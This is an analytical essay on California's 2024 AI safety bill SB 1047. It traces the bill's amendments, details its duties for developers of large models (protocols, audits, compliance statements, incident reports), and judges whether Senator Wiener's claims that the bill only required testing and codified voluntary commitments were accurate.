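# Overstated claims by supporters of California's SB 1047

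## The bill, its changing text, and who argued for it

Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047) was a California bill on the safety of the most expensive AI models. Its formal name was the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act. State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced it on 7 February 2024. The legislature passed it at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He objected mainly that the bill ignored whether an AI system was deployed in a high-risk setting, according to the veto message quoted by IAPP (2024), a privacy professionals' association.

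Wiener and his allies presented the bill as modest, saying it required little of large AI companies beyond what they had already promised or were obliged to do. Much of that description was fair, but the bill's text did not support all of it. Legislators amended the bill ten times between March and August, so a claim that was wrong in May could have become accurate by September.

### What the bill covered

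The final text is the enrolled bill, the version that both houses passed and sent to the governor. In its findings the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) gives the reason for acting: without proper human control, future AI might help people to create and spread biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, or to mount cyberattacks. The operative sections turn that worry into a defined term, "critical harm", which means any of the following when an AI model within the bill's scope causes it or "materially enables" it:

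- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon in a way that results in mass casualties
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, where a model carries out the attack or gives precise instructions for it
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a model acting with limited human oversight, where the same conduct by a human would be a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence
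- other grave harms to public safety and security of comparable severity

The text did not specify how many casualties counted as "mass casualties". It excluded harms from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, harms done by other software to which the model made no material contribution, and harms that the developer's creation, storage, use or release of the model neither caused nor materially enabled.

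A model could become a "covered model" in two ways. A company could train it with more than 10^26 operations (single arithmetic steps, the usual measure of a training run's size) at a computing cost above $100 million. Or a company could fine-tune an existing covered model (adjust its parameters with further data) using at least 3×10^25 operations at a cost above $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could change the operation thresholds, but the dollar figures could change only with inflation or by a new law. When the bill first appeared, Senator Scott Wiener's office described a model of 10^26 operations as substantially more powerful than anything then in existence, in *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence*.

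The "developer" was whoever did that initial training or fine-tuned a covered model above the second threshold. A business that only used a covered model, or fine-tuned one below that threshold, was not a developer. Companies that rented out very large computing clusters had separate duties to check their customers.

Many of a developer's duties extended to "covered model derivatives", which were copies of its model that were unmodified, altered after training by means other than fine-tuning, combined with other software, or fine-tuned below the level that made a new covered model. The clause on fine-tuned copies is oddly drafted and, read literally, covers only fine-tuning that costs more than $10 million and stays within 3×10^25 operations. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, an unsigned guide from the bill's supporters, treats any modified version as a derivative, which is probably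 what the drafters meant.

### How the text changed

Most of the disputed claims concern how sure a developer had to be of safety, whether an outsider had to audit the developer, and when the Attorney General, the state's chief law officer, could sue. The bill's provisions on all three changed during 2024. The dates and votes below come from *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), on the legislative tracker FastDemocracy.

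The spring version relied on an exemption. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), a staff analysis of the 20 March text, a developer had to decide before training whether it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that its model had a hazardous capability or might come close to one. A hazardous capability was one that made the listed catastrophes significantly easier to cause. The developer had to leave a margin for safety and allow for later modifications by others. If it could exclude the possibility, it certified this to the state under penalty of perjury and was exempt from most of the other duties. If it could not, it had to adopt a safety protocol, build in a way to shut the model down, and test again after training. The March text called the finding a "positive safety determination"; by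 mid-May it was called a "limited duty exemption".

On 5 June Wiener loosened the standard. The California Legislature's text of that date replaced the duty to exclude the possibility of danger with "reasonable assurance", and specified that this did not mean full or practical certainty. It also made the exemption simpler to obtain. A model qualified if it was no more capable in general than a model that plainly lacked hazardous capabilities, or than one already exempt. A developer that made a good-faith mistake was protected if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped running the model until it complied.

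Two weeks later, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection removed the exemption, so every developer of a covered model had the full set of duties. The committee's staff analysis for a hearing on 18 June, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), lists the removal among its amendments, along with mandatory third-party audits from 2028. According to the official digest reprinted on Plural Policy's *Scott Wiener* page, the 3 July text kept the 2028 date and required developers to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury.

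The August amendments were the largest concession to critics. Nathan Calvin described them for one of the bill's sponsors in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. They replaced "reasonable assurance" throughout with "reasonable care", the ordinary standard of negligence law. They also removed the penalty of perjury and the Frontier Model Division, a new state office that would have received developers' reports. Civil penalties now required actual harm or an imminent risk. *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), a commentary from the Washington research institute Brookings, reports that the AI company Anthropic had asked for this change in enforcement.

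Unlike the other changes, one made the bill stricter by moving the date of the first compulsory audit two years earlier, to 1 January 2026. This change was in the text by 22 August, but Calvin's list of the amendments does not include it.

| Version (2024) | Standard the developer had to meet | Outside audit | When the Attorney General could act | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 February: introduction | "Reasonable care", in the words of the senator's press release | The release mentions testing and cybersecurity, no audit | After severe harm, or when negligence posed an imminent threat, according to the release | Office of Senator Scott Wiener |
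| 20 March: Senate text | "Reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability, or take on the full duties | Audits "as appropriate" | Injunctions only after harm or at imminent risk; civil penalties without that condition | Senate Judiciary Committee |
| 5 June: first Assembly text | "Reasonable assurance" of no hazardous capability, or the full duties | Audits, through third parties "as appropriate" | As in March, with no civil penalties for violations before 2026 | California Legislature |
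| 20 June: exemption removed | "Reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk of critical harm, for every covered model | Certificate from an accredited auditor, from 2028 | Civil penalties still without a condition of harm | Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection |
| 3 July | "Reasonable assurance" | Yearly, from 1 January 2028 | Civil penalties still without a condition of harm | Plural Policy; Calvin |
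| 19 and 22 August | "Reasonable care" | Yearly, from 1 January 2026 (22 August text) | Civil penalties only for harm or imminent risk; injunctions closer to ordinary California rules | Calvin; California Legislature |
| 28 and 29 August: passage (enrolled bill) | "Reasonable care" | Yearly, from 1 January 2026 | Civil penalties for breach of the safety duties only for harm or imminent risk; injunctions listed without that condition | California Legislature |
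| 29 September: veto | None | None | Never | FastDemocracy |

The votes were also on different versions of the bill. The version the Senate first passed, by 32 to 1 on 21 May, still had the exemption and did not require a third-party audit. The Assembly passed the August text by 48 to 16, and the Senate accepted it the next day by 30 to 9.

### Who argued for it

Wiener was the bill's author and its most prominent advocate, with Senators Roth, Rubio and Stern as coauthors. Three organisations sponsored it, which in California means they formally backed it from outside the legislature. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, where Calvin was senior policy counsel, is the advocacy arm of a research group concerned with catastrophic risks from AI. The director of Economic Security California Action, Teri Olle, instead stressed the dominance of a few companies and the value of CalCompute, a public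 computing cluster that the bill would have planned for researchers and startups. Encode Justice is a youth organisation whose president, Sneha Revanur, spoke of protecting her generation.

The campaign gained credibility from Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award for their work on machine learning and endorsed the bill in Wiener's first press release. Hinton wanted "legislation with real teeth", which is somewhat at odds with the campaign's assurances that the bill demanded little. The release also included praise from Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who had run the Pentagon's AI centre, and Eric Ries, who wrote *The Lean Startup*.

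Others sympathetic to the bill were not part of the campaign. The Assembly privacy committee's staff tried to correct what they saw as misconceptions, and wrote that the requirements were "not onerous". The Brookings commentary, published two days before the veto, is mainly a defence of the bill against its opponents' errors.

Some of these people's statements were slogans and others were legal analysis. Calvin opened his overview with a slogan, calling the bill "light-touch, common-sense legislation", and no section of the bill could prove or refute "common-sense". The section-by-section summary is legal analysis. Its writers went through the August text in order and listed all its provisions, including the audit, the yearly statement of compliance and the 72-hour incident reports. Often one document contains both kinds of statement. Calvin followed his opening with an item-by-item account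 of the amendments, and the committee staff followed "not onerous" with several pages of duties. People who read on could check the adjective against the list, unlike those who met only the slogan in a speech or a headline. It is fair to judge a slogan by the impression it left, and a legal analysis by its wording and everything its writers disclosed alongside it.

### When a claim counts as overstated

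Testing a claim means comparing two readings of it with the bill's text in print on the day the claim was made. The first is the most favourable meaning the literal words can fairly bear, and the second is what a listener who had not read the bill would take from them. Where a supporter was explicitly describing announced amendments, as Calvin was in the days before the new text appeared, the comparison should be with those amendments.

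A claim is *accurate* if both its words and what a listener would naturally infer from them match the bill's text. It is *accurate but incomplete* if the words are true but would lead a listener to believe something the text contradicts. Every summary leaves things out, so an omission counts only if it matters to the point at issue. A claim is *wrong* if the text contradicts its words, even when they are read as favorably as possible.

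Opponents also made serious false claims. According to Brookings, critics claimed that developers would have to guarantee that no possible use of a model could cause catastrophe, and that they could go to jail simply for failing to foresee misuse. Finding that a supporter overstated a claim does not settle whether the bill was good.

In February, Wiener's office said that systems meeting the threshold of 10^26 operations would cost more than $100 million to train. That was a reasonable estimate at 2024 prices. Listeners would naturally conclude that the bill exempted companies that spent less, especially because the office added that only a handful of extremely large developers had any new responsibilities. But the early text had no price condition. The March version covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and any model that could be expected to perform about as well on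 common benchmarks. As computing grew cheaper, the bill would have covered smaller companies, which is the reason Brookings gives for the later addition of a price condition.

The February claim was accurate but incomplete. An amendment on 5 June added the $100 million condition to the definition and removed the benchmark test, after which the claim was accurate for models trained from scratch. The bill did not set a separate $10 million cost threshold for fine-tuned models until August.

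## The claim that the bill only asked labs to test their models

OpenAI (2024) wrote to Wiener on 21 August to oppose the bill. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, argued that the federal government should regulate the most powerful AI models and that the bill would lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave California. Wiener replied the same day in a press release, reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047*. His "bottom line" was that the bill asked the biggest developers to "do what they've already committed to doing, namely, test their large models" for catastrophic risks.

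This section examines whether testing is a fair description of what the bill required. The next covers whether the labs had really promised to test their models.

Wiener was more careful earlier in the same release. He named two "core provisions", a safety evaluation before release and the ability to shut down a model in the developer's possession. Calling them "core" implied that there were others. He also wrote that OpenAI appeared to accept these two as reasonable, because its letter criticised no provision of the bill. That is a generous reading of the letter. Kwon supported the intent behind "some" provisions and the general aim of safe development, but he objected to state officials overseeing safety protocols for weapons risks and did not discuss most of the developer's duties, including audits.

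The text current when Wiener replied was the 19 August version, according to the list of versions in BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047*, and the Assembly amended it again on 22 August. The July text already included yearly audits and certificates of compliance, and the digest on Plural Policy also lists incident reports, so Wiener cannot have been thinking of an older draft that contained little besides testing. Only the start date of the audits was still changing. Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) gave it as 2028 on 19 August, so the change to 2026 may have come the day after Wiener's reply.

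### Duties before training

Section 22603 of the enrolled bill lists the developer's safety duties, roughly in the order a company would meet them. The first group applies before training starts.

The developer first had to secure the model and any derivatives it controlled against unauthorised access, misuse and unsafe modification. The protections had to be reasonable and appropriate to the risk, and to take account of highly skilled, well-resourced attackers. The developer also had to be able to promptly shut down the training run, the model and every derivative it controlled. When doing so, it had to consider whether the shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure.

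Next came the safety and security protocol, the written plan on which much of the rest depended. It had to contain:

- protections and procedures that, if they worked, would meet the developer's duty to take reasonable care against critical harm
- a procedure for testing both the model and its derivatives, with a detailed account of how the tests dealt with later modifications
- an account of how the tests dealt with the possibility that someone might use the model to modify or build another dangerous one
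- a detailed description of how the developer would carry out its other duties under the bill
- the conditions under which the developer would shut everything down
- the procedure for changing the protocol

The developer had to word the protocol's requirements specifically enough that an outsider could readily tell whether the company had followed them. It then had to follow the protocol as written, put senior staff in charge of compliance, and review the protocol every year.

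The developer also had to publish the protocol and send a copy to the Attorney General. It could black out passages only where reasonably necessary to protect public safety, trade secrets or legally confidential information, and the Attorney General could ask for the full version. After any material change, the developer had 30 days to publish an updated copy. The last duty in this group was to take reasonable care to implement "other appropriate measures" against unreasonable risks of critical harm.

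At this stage, testing appears in the bill only as part of the contents of a document. Labs would have had to meet the security, shutdown and publication requirements no matter how well they tested their models.

### Duties before release

A developer would have had to meet the second group of duties before releasing the model or using it for anything other than training, reasonable evaluation or compliance with the law. The duties would therefore have applied to internal use too, such as a company using an unreleased model in its own accounts department.

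SB 1047 required the developer to assess whether the model was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm, and to record the tests and their results in enough detail for a third party to repeat the testing procedure. The developer also had to take reasonable care to put appropriate safeguards in place and to ensure, as far as reasonably possible, that people could trace the model's actions, and any critical harm that followed from them, back to the model.

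Wiener's description fits this part of the bill best. The August amendments had also made it more workable. Calvin explained that developers no longer had to specify their tests before training, when they might not yet know which ones they would need. But the duty went further than "test their large models" suggests, because a lab that ran excellent tests but kept only the headline scores would have been in breach.

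The bill then prohibited the developer from releasing the model, or using it beyond training and evaluation, if there was an unreasonable risk that it or a derivative would cause or materially enable a critical harm. Wiener's words can fairly be read as implying this prohibition. A duty to test is strictly different from a duty to act on the results, but few people who heard that labs must test for catastrophe would suppose that a lab could fail the test and release the model anyway.

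The developer also had to re-evaluate its procedures and safeguards every year. It had to consider industry best practice and guidance from bodies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards agency, when meeting all its obligations. This section of the bill did not apply where it strictly conflicted with a contract between the developer and a federal body.

### The yearly audit

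The bill required the developer to hire an outside auditor every year from 1 January 2026 to check its compliance with the whole of section 22603. The auditor was entitled to see unredacted material wherever the work required it. The auditor had to check what the company had done, but did not have to run new tests on the model.

In the report, the auditor had to assess in detail the steps the developer had taken to comply, identify any breaches, and recommend any improvements. The auditor also had to assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for compliance had real authority, and the lead auditor had to sign the report. The developer then had to publish it, with redactions allowed on the same three grounds as for the protocol, and send the published version to the Attorney General, who could ask for the complete one.

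The bill left the rules for auditors to the Government Operations Agency, an existing state agency. The agency had to issue binding regulations to ensure the integrity, independence, efficiency and effectiveness of audits. The regulations had to be at least consistent with federal guidance, and they needed the approval of the Board of Frontier Models, a nine-member board that the bill would have created. They were due by 1 January 2027, a year after the audit duty began, so in the first year auditors might have had nothing more definite to follow than the bill's reference to "best practices for auditors". The audit clause also mistakenly cites the subdivision on computing thresholds instead of the next one, which contains the audit regulations.

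### The statement of compliance

Each year the developer had to send the Attorney General a statement of compliance signed by its chief technology officer or someone more senior. The statement had to contain at least:

- an assessment of the nature and size of the critical harms that the model or its derivatives might reasonably cause or materially enable, with the outcome of the pre-release assessment
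- an assessment of the risk that the safety and security protocol might not be enough to prevent such harms, even if the company complied with it
- a description of how the signing officer had verified compliance, including the materials reviewed, the tests performed in support, and contact details for any third parties relied on

The second item is unusual because it required a senior executive to tell the Attorney General, in writing, how the company's own safety plan might fall short. The developer did not have to publish this statement, but the bill did not exempt it from California's public records law. The bill did exempt protocols and audit reports held by the Attorney General.

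The developer had to file the first statement within 30 days of the model's first release, or of its first use for something other than training, evaluation or legal compliance. After that, the developer had to file one every year for as long as the model, or a derivative the developer controlled, remained in commercial or public use or available for such use. A developer that had already filed a first statement for the underlying model did not have to file a separate one for a new derivative.

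### Incident reports

The developer had 72 hours to report an AI safety incident to the Attorney General. An event counted as one if it demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm in any of these ways:

- the model or a derivative acted autonomously, other than at a user's request
- someone stole, misused or gained unauthorised access to the model's weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model), or the weights escaped or the developer released them by accident
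- a technical or administrative control failed critically, including one that limited modification of the model
- someone used the model without authorisation to cause or materially enable a critical harm

The condition about increased risk was important, especially for the first item. Without it, a developer might have had to report every time a software agent ran a search nobody had asked for. The theft of a dangerous model's weights would probably have met the condition, while a trick that made a chatbot swear would not.

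The 72 hours began when the developer learned of the incident, or learned enough to reasonably believe that one had happened. A company could not postpone the deadline by waiting for its own investigation to finish. The bill made no exception for weekends and did not specify what a report had to contain.

### Computing clusters and whistleblowers

Two further sets of duties had even less to do with testing. The first fell on operators of large computing clusters, whether or not they developed any AI themselves. The bill covered a cluster if its machines were linked at more than 100 gigabits per second and it could in theory perform at least 10^20 operations per second. A cluster at that limit would need about twelve days at full theoretical speed to perform 10^26 operations, the bill's computing threshold for a covered model.

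The bill required operators of computing clusters to have written procedures for any customer who used enough computing power to train a covered model. The operator had to establish the customer's identity, means of payment and business purpose, and assess whether the customer intended to train such a model. For a repeat customer, it had to validate the information each time. It also had to log the customer's internet addresses and times of access, keep records for seven years, and be able to shut down the machines the customer was using.

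The whistleblower section protected employees who went to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner with reasonable cause to believe that the developer was breaking section 22603. It also protected those who warned of an unreasonable risk of critical harm from any AI model, even if the model was too small for the rest of the bill to cover or no law had been broken. "Employee" included contractors, corporate officers, and unpaid advisers who worked on these risks.

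Developers had to tell staff about these rights and run an internal channel for anonymous complaints. They had to update whoever complained at least monthly, show the complaints at least quarterly to directors and officers not implicated in the matter, and keep the records for at least seven years.

### A calendar for one model

To see how these duties would have fitted together, suppose Newsom had signed the bill and a fictional developer, Larkspur, spends $200 million on the computing for a model, using more than 10^26 operations. Larkspur starts training the model on 1 March 2026, releases it on 1 September 2026, and withdraws it from all use three years later.

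| Date | What Larkspur has to do | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| By 28 February 2026 | Secure the model, build the shutdown capability, adopt the protocol, put senior staff in charge | The public and the Attorney General (redacted protocol) |
| During 2026 | Hire the first auditor, publish the report | The public and the Attorney General (redacted report) |
| By 31 August 2026 | Assess the model, record the tests, add safeguards, make the model's actions traceable | Nobody yet; Larkspur keeps the test records |
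| By 1 October 2026 | File the first statement of compliance | The Attorney General |
| By 1 March 2027, then yearly | Review the protocol and re-evaluate the safeguards | The public and the Attorney General, within 30 days of a material change to the protocol |
| During 2027, then yearly | Commission a further audit, now under the state's rules | The public and the Attorney General (redacted report) |
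| By 1 October 2027 and 1 October 2028 | File the second and third statements | The Attorney General |
| Within 72 hours of learning of an incident | Report it | The Attorney General |
| Until 1 September 2034 | Keep the full protocol with its revisions, the test records and the full audit reports | The Attorney General, who may ask for the protocol and the audit reports |

The last row reflects a rule that appears three times in section 22603. The developer had to keep these documents for as long as the model was available and for five years afterwards.

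Several of the dates are interpretations. The bill fixed the 30-day, 72-hour and five-year periods, but for most other duties it specified only "annually", without a day to count from. It set no deadline for publishing an audit report and did not specify when the audits could stop. The duty to file statements ended when the model went out of use, but the audit clause had no such limit, so Larkspur's lawyers would have had to decide whether a company with no model left in service still needed an auditor.

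Small changes in the facts would also have moved the deadlines. If Larkspur's staff began using the model for ordinary business on 1 August 2026, the company would have had to have the assessment and safeguards ready before that day, and its first statement would have been due on 31 August, the day before the public release. If the company learned at 9 a.m. on Friday 13 November 2026 that someone had stolen the weights, and the theft met the test of increased risk, its report would have been due by 9 a.m. on Monday.

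If nothing went wrong and the protocol never changed, the Attorney General would have received about eight documents over the model's life: one protocol, three statements and about four audit reports. That is not many, though preparing each one would have taken far more work than sending it. For Wiener's claim, the kind of document matters more than the number. The protocol would have described the tests in advance and the statements would have given the outcome of the assessment, but none of the eight would have been simply a record of a test.

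### Whether testing was a fair summary

There is a good case for Wiener's wording, because "test" is probably the best single verb for describing the bill. Many of the other duties were there to make the testing credible or to make companies act on it. The protocol described the tests, the statement reported the result of the assessment, and the auditor checked that the company had done what it described. The prohibition on release depended on what a developer learned about its model.

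Journalists with no stake in the bill described it the same way. In the *Fortune* article *Landmark bill aimed at reducing AI’s potentially catastrophic danger*, Brice (2024) introduced it as the first in the country to require companies building large models "to test them for safety".

The campaign also disclosed the bill's other requirements. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* covered the audit, the yearly statement and the 72-hour reports, as well as the 30-day deadline for the first statement, the customer checks and the whistleblower rules. The time stamp in its web address suggests that it went online on about 19 August, two days before Wiener's reply.

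The guide does omit the five years of record-keeping, the rank of the officer who had to sign the statement, the date of the first audit and what counted as a reportable incident. It mentions the protections for whistleblowers but not the internal complaints channel that developers had to run. In describing the customer checks, it mistakenly refers to customers who intend to "deploy" a covered model, while the bill refers to those who intend to train one. These gaps are ordinary for a short guide, and a reader would still have learned about every main kind of duty in the bill.

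But most people who came across Wiener's sentence were not reading the guide alongside it, so what they learned depended on the article that quoted it. CIO Dive, a trade publication for technology managers, quoted the sentence in a piece that also listed the shutdown capability, the statement of compliance, the whistleblower protections and the audit date. Brice likewise described the audit and the incident reports a few paragraphs after her opening. PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill* quoted Wiener's sentence with no such list. Its readers learned that the bill contained "new safety requirements" and that companies would have to test their products thoroughly, but they had no reason to suspect that an auditor or the Attorney General had a role in it.

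The wording encouraged that impression, because "namely" introduces a full specification of what someone has just mentioned. If Wiener had written that the bill asked labs "above all" to test their models, there would be little to object to.

Senator Scott Wiener's office gave a similar description a week later. Its release, *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, said developers would have to test their models and put in place "common-sense guardrails" against risk. It also mentioned whistleblower protection and the public computing cluster, but none of the three reporting duties. "Guardrails" can reasonably cover cybersecurity and a shutdown switch, but hardly a published auditor's report or an executive's signed statement to the Attorney General.

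These omissions mattered because the missing duties change who is involved. A lab can test a model by itself and keep the results private. The audit would have given an outsider access to confidential material, the statement would have required an executive to sign the company's account of its own compliance, and the incident rule would have required the company to report serious failures to the state within three days. Supporters had good reason to want these duties, since a safety test that nobody outside the company can check is worth much less, which makes it odd to leave them out of a description of the bill.

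Companies were arguing about these duties at the time. Brice reports that Anthropic was still wary of "expansive reporting requirements", even though by then it thought the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. A legislator or voter who knew only Wiener's description of the bill could not have understood that concern.

Law firms that described the bill for their clients did not treat it as just a testing rule either. Davis Wright Tremaine (2024) wrote of "a number of substantial obligations", and Kilpatrick's *Proposed California AI Law SB 1047* (2024) called it "complex and far-reaching". These descriptions should carry somewhat less weight because firms that sell compliance advice gain when a law looks demanding. The list of duties in Inside Global Tech, a blog of the law firm Covington, is better evidence because anyone can check it against the bill. It divides the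 duties into those that applied before training, those that applied before deployment and those that continued afterwards. The audits, statements, incident reports and whistleblower rules all fall in the last group, which contains no duty to test.

Senator Scott Wiener's office later treated outside audits as an achievement in their own right. In a 2026 press release, it credited Illinois with the country's first law requiring third-party safety auditors, and listed that law beside the earlier California and New York laws as a further step. The release is not evidence of what Wiener had in mind in August 2024, but it makes it hard to argue that an audit requirement is a mere detail of a duty to test.

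Wiener's remark about "core provisions" described the bill accurately, whatever one thinks of the agreement he attributed to OpenAI. His bottom line was accurate but incomplete. The bill did ask large labs to test their models for catastrophic risk, and he never used the word "only". The section-by-section summary shows that the campaign did not conceal the other duties, but people who heard only the slogan would have concluded that a lab with a good testing programme had little more to do. The lab would still have needed an auditor, a signed yearly statement and a way of alerting the Attorney General within 72 hours.

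## The claim that the bill wrote existing voluntary commitments into law

In his reply to OpenAI, Wiener cited the labs' promise to test their models. He made a similar claim about the whole bill a week later, when the Assembly passed it on 28 August. His office quoted him calling it a "light touch" measure that "codifies commitments that the largest AI companies have already voluntarily made". He repeated the sentence the next day, after the final Senate vote, in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*. In 2025 his office also used the verb "codify" for a successor bill, SB 53.

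Wiener had put it more carefully earlier in the summer, in a 1 July letter to two prominent opponents of the bill, the startup incubator Y Combinator and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. He noted that the labs had already agreed to safety measures at the White House, and wrote that the bill made "these and other important safety requirements a matter of law" (Wiener, 2024, *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*). He acknowledged with the words "and other" that the bill went beyond what the labs had promised.

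Some of his allies were careful too, and only the press releases applied the claim to the whole bill. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote in June that the bill's risk assessments broadly aligned with "procedures these developers already claim to implement". That comparison covered only one of the bill's duties and did not confirm that developers followed the procedures. In August, Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, one of the bill's sponsors, replied to critics in Congress in *Setting the Record Straight*, arguing that "many of the top labs" had agreed at the White House to test for critical harm and take precautions before release.

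### What the companies had promised

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to eight commitments with the Biden administration. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) contains the original text. Four of the commitments overlap substantially with SB 1047:

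- to have staff and outside experts attack new models in search of dangerous behaviour, a practice called red-teaming, with attention to weapons, cyberattacks and the ability of a model to copy itself
- to protect unreleased model weights against hackers and insiders
- to publish a report on each significant new model, including its safety evaluations and the results of adversarial tests
- to "work toward" sharing information about risks with other companies and governments

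The other four commitments concerned rewards for people who find flaws, the marking of AI-generated sound and images, research on bias and privacy, and the use of AI against problems such as cancer and climate change. SB 1047 addressed almost none of these, so it would have codified roughly half of what the companies had promised at the White House. Wiener never claimed that the bill codified every commitment, so this does not count against him.

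The scope of the pledges is less clear. They applied only to generative models more powerful than "the current industry frontier", which included GPT-4 and Claude 2. If that meant the frontier of July 2023, the pledges would have covered almost any model above SB 1047's thresholds. If it meant the frontier at the time of each release, they would have covered a new model only if it was more powerful than every model already released.

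The second set of promises is closer to the bill. On 21 May 2024, around a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the same commitments. AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, reproduces the text as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company promised to publish a safety framework for severe risks before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The framework had to set thresholds for intolerable risk and explain how the company would stay below them. If it could not stay below them, the company promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

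SB 1047 cannot have taken its requirement for a written safety protocol from the later Seoul commitments, because the bill's March text already included it. The commitments and the bill developed at the same time, which may be why they resemble each other.

The White House document is Wiener's best support. The administration called the commitments "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations", and the companies intended to keep them until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force. A legislator who wanted to turn the commitments into law was doing what the administration and the companies had anticipated.

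### The duties set against the commitments

The table compares the duties in the enrolled bill with both sets of promises. A match is full if a company that kept its promise would have met, or very nearly met, the duty. It is partial if the promise covered the same subject but omitted something important that the bill required. It is absent if a company could have kept every promise and done nothing towards the duty.

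| Duty in the enrolled bill | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure the model against theft and misuse | Cybersecurity and insider-threat safeguards for unreleased weights | The same, as part of the safety framework | Full |
| Be able to shut the model down promptly | Nothing | Stop developing or deploying in the extreme case | Partial |
| Write a safety protocol and publish it with redactions | Disclose safety procedures in public reports | Publish a safety framework, leaving out sensitive details | Full |
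| Follow the protocol, put senior staff in charge, review it yearly | General support for safety teams | Keep to the commitments, assign roles, review continuously | Full |
| Show the Attorney General the full protocol on request | Work toward sharing information with governments | Share details with "trusted actors" as appropriate | Partial |
| Assess the model before release | Internal and outside red-teaming | Assess risks before deployment | Full |
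| Record tests so that others can repeat them, and keep the records | Publish evaluations and adversarial test results | Report capabilities and limitations | Partial |
| Put safeguards in place against critical harm | Nothing specific | Keep risks below set thresholds | Full |
| Make the model's actions traceable to it | Mark AI-generated sound and images | The same | Partial |
| Do not release a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Nothing | Do not deploy above the company's own thresholds | Partial |
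| Hire an outside auditor yearly and publish the report | Outside red-teaming | Explain how outsiders take part, "if at all" | Absent |
| Send the Attorney General a signed yearly statement of compliance | Public model reports | Public information on implementation | Absent |
| Report safety incidents within 72 hours | Work toward sharing information on risks | The same | Partial |
| Protect whistleblowers and run a complaints channel | Nothing | Nothing | Absent |
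| Check customers of large computing clusters | Nothing | Nothing | Absent |

Five duties match fully, six match partly and four have no match. These totals matter little, since they depend on how one divides the duties. But apart from publishing the protocol, the fully matched duties all concern what a company does with its own model and staff. Three of the four duties with no match would have given outsiders some way to find out whether the company had carried out those duties.

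Several of the partial matches could be counted as matches or as differences. The ban on unreasonably risky releases looks very close to the Seoul promise not to deploy, but at Seoul each company set its own risk threshold, with government input "as appropriate". Under the bill, a court could have decided that the threshold was wrong. The promise went further than the bill on training, because companies at Seoul also agreed not to develop a model whose risks they could not contain, while SB 1047's ban covered only use and release.

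It is also debatable whether the voluntary commitments already covered the Attorney General's access to the full protocol. At Seoul, the companies agreed to share with trusted actors what they could not publish. Those actors included their "home governments", which the text defines as the governments of the countries where the companies have their headquarters. OpenAI could therefore have kept that promise by sharing the information with the federal government, without sending anything to California.

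### Red-teaming and model reports

The audit and the statement of compliance are the duties most easily mistaken for promises the companies had already made. Suppose Larkspur, the fictional developer, had signed both sets of commitments and kept them scrupulously. It invites biologists to spend three weeks trying to get dangerous advice out of its unreleased model, fixes the problems they find, and publishes a long report on the results.

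Larkspur has now kept its promises on outside red-teaming and public reporting, but an auditor under SB 1047 would instead have checked whether the company had its security measures in place before training began, whether it ran the tests that its protocol described, and whether the executive in charge of compliance could have held up the release. The auditor would have needed internal papers, which the biologists could do without, and Larkspur would have had to publish the findings.

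*White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023), an Associated Press report carried by PBS, noted that some of the companies' original commitments called for third-party oversight without specifying who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. The Seoul text also left this open, because companies only had to explain how, "if at all", outsiders were involved in checking their adherence to the framework. A company could have kept that promise by stating that no outsiders were involved.

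The December 2023 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework came closer. It provided for independent third parties to audit the company's evaluation results, at intervals OpenAI would choose. This is a precedent for part of the bill's audit, but it was one company's policy, it had no yearly schedule, and it covered whether the results were sound rather than whether OpenAI had followed a set of rules.

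Larkspur's public report would not have substituted for a statement of compliance either. Companies write such reports for customers, researchers and journalists, and under the White House text they could leave out findings on dangerous capabilities that it would be irresponsible to publish. The statement of compliance was meant for the Attorney General. If something later went wrong, the Attorney General would have known which executive had vouched for what.

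### Companies that had only promised to write a plan

In August 2024, a full match in the table did not always mean that a company was already doing what the bill required. When the UK government announced the Seoul commitments, it explained that companies without a safety framework had until early 2025 to publish one.

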